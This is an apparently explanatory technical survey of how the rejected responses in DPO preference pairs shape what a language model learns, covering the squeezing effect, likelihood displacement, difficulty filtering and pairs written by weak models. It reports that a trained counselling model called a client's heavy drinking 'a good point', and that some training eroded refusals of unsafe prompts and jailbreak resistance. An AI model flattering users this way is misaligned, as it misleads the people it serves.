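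Among common failures, how often a model made them mattered less. Before training, Llama confronted clients in 24% of its replies, Qwen3 in 35% and Qwen2.5 in 60%. Yet after training against confrontation, all three won between 38% and 40% of the comparisons on the goal.

The downside of that result was that the models became less willing to keep the goal in view, which nobody had trained them to do. When one client said that five or six beers in an evening wasn't much, the original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking, whereas the trained model called the client's remark a good point. Simply telling the untrained model to respect the client's position gave 45% on the goal and 81% on autonomy. A rejected response that the target often writes gives training something to change, but it doesn't determine what the target will write instead.

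The goal scores are less certain. Three people with counselling training agreed only weakly with one another when they rated single replies for the goal, although the majority of them chose the same reply as the judge in 76% of the comparisons that had a winner.

### Why lowering an improbable response changes little

DPO's implicit reward depends on ratios of probabilities, but users notice how often a mistake happens. Suppose training reduces one kind of mistake from 30% of the target's answers to 3%. The log probability of that mistake falls by 2.3, and 27 answers in every hundred change. If training reduces another kind from one in a million answers to one in a billion, the log probability falls by 6.9, but users won't notice the difference. With beta at 0.1, the first change adds 0.23 to the implicit reward margin and the second adds 0.69.

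These figures concern kinds of response rather than individual texts. Any particular 200-token text is extremely improbable, even one the target has just written. If the target gives each token a probability of 0.6, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-44}$. A failed response from the target is useful because the target is likely to write similar ones, and training against one lowers the probability of the others.

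In DPO, a scripted failure still starts with the same weight as one of the target's most common mistakes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, showed that the loss can even approach its minimum just by making the rejected response less likely. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The last two rows below are invented outcomes for that case, with beta set to 0.1.

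| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Chosen doubles, rejected halves | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Chosen halves, rejected almost vanishes | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.52 |

The last outcome has the lowest loss, even though the target has become half as likely to write the chosen response and now writes something outside the pair 80% of the time. The calculation doesn't show which outcome training will reach. Cho and colleagues also note that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This matters less in a real network, because the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities cancels the growth.

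Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the target's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero only halves the mixture, so the loss can't keep falling through that reduction alone. For a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the probability of the chosen response can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting value, which is 0.2 in the example.

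An older remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings (a beta of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1), the SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. Training then mostly teaches the model to imitate the chosen response.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an improbable response can also do harm. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced this to the last step of a language model's calculation. The network gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $l$ changes the scores as follows:

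$$z_l \to z_l - \eta\,(1-\pi_l), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Each of the other scores rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. Because probabilities must sum to one, tokens with small boosts become less likely. The table shows one large step ($\eta = 1$) on four invented tokens.

| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
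|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A gains ten points because B and C also become less likely. If a better answer requires C, that answer becomes a third less likely. Pushing down A, the target model's usual choice, makes all three alternatives more likely.

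Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They add that the effect tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models do, and when the rejected token is improbable. External responses are therefore more prone to it, since a different writer often picks words to which the target assigns low probability. None of the various responses they tracked during DPO on external pairs became more probable. They suggest that the lost probability goes to the continuations the target already rates most likely, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

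The example includes only the downward push. If the chosen and rejected responses differed only in the token at one position, the upward push on the chosen token would cancel the squeeze and leave all the other scores unchanged. In real pairs, the two texts soon diverge, and every later token of the rejected response follows words that the chosen response doesn't contain. For those tokens, the downward push acts alone, and it can affect the chosen response through the network's shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this case.

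Pairs lose weight as they become well separated, but this may happen too late to limit the damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text, reports squeezing with "easy negatives", rejected responses so poor that the loss is already small. The downward push on these responses is often still disproportionately large.

To reduce the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the target more likely to write the rejected responses, so DPO pushes them down from a higher starting probability, which weakens the effect. Sampling the rejected responses from the target also gives them a high starting probability, but without teaching the target new mistakes.

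### When the two responses are too close

The chosen response can also lose probability when the rejected one is likely but nearly equivalent to it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this drop in probability "likelihood displacement" and studied it in a very simple case. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, in which the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement.

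When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Such displacement wasn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost nearly all of its probability, but mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes".

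The cause is how the network scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and stores another vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including the meaning that made the chosen token right. Any third token whose vector points in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

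In this invented example, the first number in each vector measures agreement and the second measures how plain the word is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), so training adds (1, 1) to the hidden vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
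| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now about 125 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "Never" is a stronger form of disagreement than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement. The score of "Yes" rises, while the score of "No" doesn't change. This example keeps the token vectors fixed. Actual training also adjusts them, which helps the chosen token, so displacement isn't inevitable.

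For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of closeness that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher CHES score means the two responses are closer. To test the score, the researchers ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from the bottom to the top of the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest group and fell in the others, with larger drops in groups with higher scores.

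Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that similar wording causes the fall in the chosen responses' probability. To check this, Razin and colleagues repeated the test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and with the similarity of the final hidden vectors alone. With either measure, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group. The fall seems to depend on how close the two responses are in the target's internal vectors over the whole response, which shared words don't reliably indicate.

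### How preferring one refusal to another led to compliance

Safety training can make a model refuse less often when the rejected responses are too similar to the preferred ones. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge model preferred refusals to other responses, and PairRM chose between the two when both were refusals or neither was. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

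Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to have high scores, and training on either type alone made refusals rarer. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than the filter did. So did using the benchmark's own responses, which many different models had written and people had labelled. The difference within each pair explains these results better than the source of the responses does, because the filtered pairs also worked and were written entirely by the models being trained.

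Wang, Chen and colleagues found that, of their seven training sets, pairs of the model's own responses produced the safest models. The two results are compatible if their models, which had only been through SFT, refused less often and so produced fewer pairs of two refusals, but they don't report how many such pairs there were. As a model becomes safer, random pairs of its own responses to unsafe prompts will more often contain two refusals, so this problem is likely to grow in later rounds of training.

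*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon. It traces both to the downward push on rejected responses, which changes the model fastest in directions where the loss has the highest curvature, and proposes a training method that avoids high-curvature regions. In both cases the chosen response becomes less probable, but the warning signs differ. Ren and Sutherland's analysis points to rejected responses that the target rarely writes, while most of the refusals in Razin and colleagues' study were responses that the target wrote very often.

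### Pairs that are too easy

At the other extreme, the rejected response can be so bad that the model soon stops learning anything from the pair. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, attribute many such failures to the prompt. If a prompt is ambiguous or lacks information, even a good model will sometimes produce nonsense, which then becomes the rejected response.

GPT-4o rated 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether the prompt has an answer. Llama-3-8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them.

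| Prompts | Best of 16 | Worst of 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| High quality | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |

Better prompts raised the worst response more than the best one, so the gap between them narrowed by about a tenth. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the pairs more informative, because the model takes longer to separate a better rejected response from the chosen one, which keeps the pair's weight up. Their argument depends on a large difference in reward scores leading to a large implicit margin, which they didn't measure.

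GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts whose weaker response scored below a threshold, and the target model answered the rewritten prompts and was trained on the new pairs. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 7.5% to 11.9% with the original prompts and to 18.8% with the rewritten ones. Mistral 7B reached 13.0% and 14.6%, respectively.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second experiment with Llama, a fine-tuned Llama model instead of GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. The original prompts gave 17.6% and the rewritten ones 19.0%, so most of the first experiment's seven-point gain may come from an unusually weak baseline. With a different reward model for both selection and ranking, the gain was 0.6 points. Rewriting the prompts also improved the chosen responses, so the results are consistent with a benefit from better rejected responses but don't isolate it.

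Discarding pairs worked worse than repairing them. When Lee and colleagues filtered the original data by reward, Llama reached 9.0%, less than with all the original pairs. Filtering also left fewer pairs to train on, so the lower score doesn't show that the discarded pairs were good.

### Pairs that are too hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that some pairs make the target worse because it can't learn them. They first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets each, and recorded when each of 300 test pairs reached an implicit reward margin of 0.4 and stayed above it. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs.

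Measuring learning time directly means checking every pair after every update, which takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used loss on held-out pairs as a substitute. They split the data in half, trained on one half with DPO and measured the DPO loss on the other, then swapped the halves. Doing this for three random splits gave six trained models and three losses for each pair. Across pairs, average loss and average learning time had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93.

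They then trained four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the binarized UltraFeedback. Adding the harder half of the pairs to the easier half lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4% on average, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM. They saw the same pattern on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Presenting the easy pairs from easiest to hardest worked about as well as shuffling them, so the improvement came from leaving out the hard pairs.

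Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels were the cause by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs when training Mistral 7B. The model did no better, so most of the hard pairs can't have been mislabeled. A sizeable minority could still have been, because reversing every label also spoils the correct ones. Changing the learning rate and mixing random pairs into each step didn't help either.

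Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the models' capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the smaller dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted through ten runs. Their filtered version of DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO.

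The DPO weight helps explain why hard pairs do harm while easy ones only waste compute. Once training has separated an easy pair to a margin of 2, its weight is 0.12. A hard pair that the target still ranks the wrong way round, at a margin of −1, has a weight of 0.73, six times as much. Hard pairs therefore supply most of the gradient late in training. If the target can't learn what makes one response better, it can still lower the loss by memorising details of those texts.

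Some pairs may also count as "hard" because the responses are short or nearly identical, even if any model could identify the better one. Gao and colleagues set beta at 0.01, so a margin of 0.4 requires the log-probability of the chosen response to rise by 40 relative to that of the rejected one. When the responses differ in style, hundreds of tokens can contribute to this change, but if they differ in a single word, that word's relative probability would need to change by a factor of about $10^{17}$.

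### Where the measures disagree

Researchers use at least five measures to describe the rejected response, and the same pair can look useful on one and useless on another.

| Measure | What it captures | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the target, per token | How familiar this exact wording is | An external response can have a low value although the target makes the same mistake in other words |
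| Share of the target's own samples with the same fault | How often the target fails in this way | The result depends on how a judge sorts the samples |
| Implicit reward margin during training | How far training has separated the pair | It starts at zero for every pair and also grows for responses that the target never writes |
| CHES | How close the responses are inside the target | Longer rejected responses tend to get higher scores |
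| Difference in a judge's scores | The quality gap | It takes no account of the target |

Length affects CHES because nearly all hidden vectors in current models point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between them are positive, so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length before using CHES as a filter. Computing the score takes only one run of the model over the data before training, whereas Gao and colleagues' measure of difficulty requires training six models first.

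The scripted confrontations show that a pair can have a large quality gap even when the target model is unlikely to produce the rejected response. In one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the judge scored the chosen reply 3 out of 3 for attunement to the client and the rejected one 0. Yet training on scripted failures increased the margin without changing the model's replies. Two refusals of the same request have the opposite problem, since both are likely but neither is much better than the other. Separability, the measure behind the safety results of Wang, Chen and colleagues, describes a whole dataset and can be high even if the two responses in each pair are equally good.

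The experiments also varied different properties. Chen and colleagues' results mainly concern likelihood, but they didn't hold the quality gap constant. In the refusal experiment and the study of prompts, the target wrote both responses, so those results concern closeness among responses that were already likely. Gao and colleagues measured neither property directly. The target didn't write their UltraFeedback pairs, and a pair might have been hard because the responses were close, because the wording was unfamiliar, or because its label went against the pattern in the other pairs.

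The likelihood of a rejected response also changes as the target learns. Training on a fixed dataset keeps lowering the probability of the target's own failures even after they have become rare, which risks the squeezing effect. Sampling new responses from the target avoids this, because failures it has stopped making no longer appear.

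## Does the external model have to be stronger than the target?

An external model doesn't have to be stronger than the target for the target to learn from its responses through DPO. Two models that are no better than the target can write both responses in a pair, as long as one model is clearly better than the other. SFT on the same responses usually makes the target worse, because the target learns to imitate them. Experimental results differ on how much more a target gains when the chosen responses come from a much stronger model.

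### Pairs written by small models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the main test in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but no preference training. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI had used much stronger models to build preference data for it. Models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000.

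Geng and colleagues kept only the original prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared them. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. They also built two datasets from other pairs of small models, trained the target on each with DPO, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following.

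| Preference data (chosen over rejected) | Chosen writer's own average | Target's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models, most of them stronger | 63.0 |

The best preference data from small models did as well as the original data. This also held for a second target, OLMo 2 7B after SFT. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' own preference data. GPT-4o ranked the larger model's response higher in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training the Tülu model on those rankings gave an average of 62.9. SimPO, a variant of DPO by Meng and colleagues, gave 62.4 with the original rule of always preferring the larger model's response.

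Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the target on average, but their scores differ widely on some benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1% and the target scored 31.2%. The target gained an average of 8.1 points on the seven benchmarks where Qwen was ahead, and 2.6 points on the four where Qwen was behind. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from learning from a model that was better at the task.

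The external model's greater ability can't explain all of the target's gains. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the target rose from 71.3% to 78.6%, although Qwen scored only 64.0%. The dataset with chosen responses written by Qwen 2.5 1.5B gives cleaner evidence, because that model was far weaker than the target overall and clearly better only on MATH. With MATH excluded, the target still gained more than a point on average.

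### Learning from a difference

Geng and colleagues call their explanation the delta learning hypothesis. They propose that DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so some pairs can improve a target even though SFT on the chosen responses wouldn't. A target that already writes better responses than both can still improve in the way that the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

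They tested this by counting the bold headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training data | Headings per answer after training |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

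SFT on answers with three headings made the model use fewer headings, because it already used more than three. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the number nearly fourteenfold, until the model was turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

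The result fits the DPO optimum that Pan and colleagues derived, which depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected writers' probabilities, not on either writer's quality. It also shows that DPO can amplify a harmless difference between two writers far too much, because the pairs contained no signal to stop at a sensible number of headings.

A second test used pairs that differed in general quality instead of a single feature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always picking its most likely next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same prompts. The 8B model then trained on pairs that marked its own response as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7.

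The gain of 0.4 points is small, although seven of the eight scores went up. It is still interesting because the model never saw a chosen response better than what it could already write. Old external data produced a comparable gain. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and DPO on the remaining pairs raised the larger model's average to 64.5. SFT on the chosen responses in those pairs lowered it to 56.1.

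None of these experiments included pairs in which the target wrote both responses and a judge ranked them. The results show that pairs from weak external models can match pairs from strong ones, but not that either kind beats the target's own ranked pairs.

### How two weak teachers can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Each input $x$ is a random list of $d$ numbers, and a hidden list of weights $\theta^*$ determines the correct label, which is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A model is another list of weights, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. It is always right at 0°, right 80% of the time at 36°, and no better than chance at 90°.

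Two teachers label each input, and the student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's label $y_c$ to the weaker teacher's label $y_r$. For a single input, the update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

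where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers' weights. The stronger teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, so subtracting one from the other leaves something that points partly towards $\theta^*$, however weak both teachers are. It also leaves a mixture of their errors. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. Each $e$ is a model's error, the part of its weights, scaled to length one, that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the stronger teacher's lead and shrinks as the student improves. The right side is large when the stronger teacher shares the student's errors and the weaker teacher doesn't, because training then reinforces those errors.

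If the student is correct 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the left side is 0.096. With only two weights, an error can lie on one side of $\theta^*$ or the other. If the student and the stronger teacher err on the same side and the weaker teacher on the opposite side, the right side is 0.84 and training makes the student worse. With thousands of weights, errors in random directions are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

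The proof shows that the student can improve, but possibly only by a tiny amount. In this example, if the three errors are at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. If training continues far past that peak, the teachers' errors dominate and accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of both teachers.

The assumption of random errors also favors the method, because language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The argument explains how weak pairs can help, but it isn't enough to predict which pairs of language models will help.

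### Where the gains level off

To find out how large the difference must be, Geng and colleagues used all seven Qwen 2.5 chat models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and a dataset's quality gap is the difference between its two models' average scores.

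The trained target improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although many models wrote it and GPT-4o ranked it. Both this data and the Qwen 3B data have average gaps above 0.55, which may be why they gave equal results. The threshold is specific to this judge, these prompts and this target. Because it describes a dataset's average gap, it doesn't justify discarding individual pairs with a smaller one.

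Higher-quality chosen responses helped until their writer was about as good as the target. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was the only chosen writer much weaker than the target, and datasets with its responses as the chosen ones helped less than the gap between their chosen and rejected responses would predict. Geng and colleagues then compared the best-performing dataset for each larger chosen writer and found that writers stronger than the target added little. The Tülu 3 chosen responses averaged 4.44 in GPT-4o's scoring and those by Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 3.98, yet training on either produced equally good models. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the writer was stronger than the target, and even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses gained less than DPO with Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen writer. The target had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left little for more SFT to add.

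Two of the 21 datasets made the target worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses. The 32B model wrote the rejected responses in one, and the 14B model wrote them in the other. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training, an effect called likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were much better than the target's own, so DPO was training the target away from good behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, because the rejected responses were also much better than the target's own in the dataset that paired chosen 32B responses with rejected 14B ones, and that dataset did no harm.

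Training on the difference between two models' responses can also make the target worse. Geng and colleagues measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The target's average score on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak, scoring 57.6 to Qwen 1.5B's 71.1, so DPO may have passed this weakness on to the target.

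But the score also fell to 82.0 when Llama 3B wrote the chosen responses and Llama 1B the rejected ones, even though the 3B model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original data. All these datasets share the same prompts, which probably contribute to the fall. The refusal rate for plainly harmful requests stayed near 96%.

### An experiment in which better chosen responses kept helping

Pan and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT but reached a different conclusion about the chosen responses. They collected several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, including newer ones from the Tülu 3 data and from Mistral models. They scored the responses with a reward model and kept five per prompt, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. They did the same for 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations.

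They then changed one side of the pair at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%), averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 12.7%. The reward scores are for the UltraFeedback pairs.

| Chosen over rejected | Average score of chosen | Quality gap | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | −4.90 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
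| Medium over worst | −4.18 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | 5.3 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | 7.6 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 19.6 |

Better chosen responses raised the UltraFeedback win rate by 10.7 points when the rejected response was always the worst one. Varying the rejected response changed the win rate by only 2.9 points when the chosen response was always the best one.

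Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so the top half of the table alone can't separate the two effects. Comparing "low over worst" with "best over medium" separates them, because the gaps are similar. "Best over medium", which has the better chosen responses, gave a win rate 8.4 points higher.

Pan and colleagues also built datasets to isolate the effect of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. In one comparison, the chosen responses were identical and only the rejected ones differed. Widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. In another comparison, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. When they kept the gap near 3.5 points and improved the chosen responses by about two points, the win rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0%.

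### Can both results be right?

The two studies largely agree about the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that widening it stops helping once it is large enough, and Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback pairs may all have been past that point. The smallest gap among those datasets was 1.3 points, which under the Bradley-Terry rule means the chosen response would win about 79% of the time. GPT-4o preferred the chosen response about as often in the Qwen 3B data, where widening the gap had already stopped helping. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different judges, but gaps that were already large enough would explain why replacing the rejected response made so little difference.

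The results conflict on whether chosen responses better than the target's own produce larger gains. This could be because Pan and colleagues' responses were mostly worse than what the target could write. Better responses would then help until they reached the target's level, as in the Qwen experiments. That is unlikely for Pan and colleagues' best group, because SFT on those responses alone raised the win rate to 35.8%. Those responses must have been much better than the target's own answers to such requests. The lower groups may have been near or below the target's level, but the target was not measured on the same scale.

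The choice of benchmark accounts for another part. Between the worst and the best chosen responses, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.7 points, while scores on tests of mathematics, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness rose by 0.9 to 6.1. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, so a rise of 10.7 points on it would add about one point to the average. But the benchmark can't explain everything, because even on AlpacaEval 2 the target scored higher with Qwen 3B's chosen responses (36.1%) than with the better-rated ones in the Tülu 3 data (32.8%).

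The most promising explanation is that the two teams varied quality differently. Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all the chosen responses. A larger model writes better answers on average but not to every prompt, and its characteristic patterns appear in every chosen response. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best available response to each prompt, regardless of its source. Selecting prompt by prompt may give the target a more useful signal than using a larger model for every prompt. It may also favour features that both the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge score highly. Neither study compared the two methods on the same prompts.

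### Why pairs from two models sometimes fail

Curci and colleagues tested the method on more targets, and their single-pair data did worse than judged data. OLMo 2 1B did not improve on average with the single-pair data, although Geng and colleagues had found no disadvantage for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Curci and colleagues' training records suggest that the targets were learning to recognise the writer. Training accuracy, measured by the implicit reward margin, was higher by about 27% with single pairs than with the other kind of data, but single pairs gave lower benchmark scores.

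The two studies also differed in the length of their responses, which could matter. In Curci and colleagues' main dataset, the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones by a median of 510 characters, so length often predicted the label. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777. They think this is because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

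Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the length limit, which removes an artificial cue but also an obvious failure that the target could learn to avoid. Neither Geng's team nor Curci and colleagues tested whether this caused the difference. Length can't be the whole explanation, since their OLMo pairs did poorly without any length imbalance.

The 8-billion-parameter Tülu result therefore shows that weak pairs can be enough, but not that any two models of different sizes will work. Anyone who uses the size rule needs to compare it with judged data on their own target model.

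### Use in released models

Two openly documented model families use pairs of this kind, but neither relies on weak chosen responses. The Olmo 3 preference data includes pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3 Think 32B, the largest reasoning model in the family, as narrowing the gap to Qwen3-32B, so the model that wrote the chosen responses was still stronger than the target. Olmo 3 also isn't independent confirmation of the delta learning hypothesis, because it comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers behind the hypothesis work.

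In the final recipe, described in slides from RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the Olmo team kept a judge for part of the data, included weak models in the pool, and took the worst response as the rejected one. They then added the pairs labelled by model size. Both steps keep the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses wide.

According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that pairs labelled by a judge and pairs labelled by model size complement each other, with neither clearly better. Ettinger and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This supports including a DPO stage, regardless of the source of its data.

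Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first. Its developers used the Tülu 3 preference data for direct answers but found no equivalent for reasoning, so they generated their own pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B.

The model that wrote the chosen responses has more than ten times as many parameters as the target. It also wrote part of the target's SFT data, so the target had already been trained on its style. The SmolLM3 post appeared in the same month as Geng and colleagues' paper and doesn't mention their hypothesis, so the RLHF Book slides describe SmolLM3 as having converged on a similar set-up.

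Hugging Face trained the model with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, and reports that this method gave better results than DPO in internal tests. The post does not compare the Qwen pairs with judged pairs or with ranked responses from SmolLM3 itself.

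## Who should rank the responses: people, a stronger model or the model itself?

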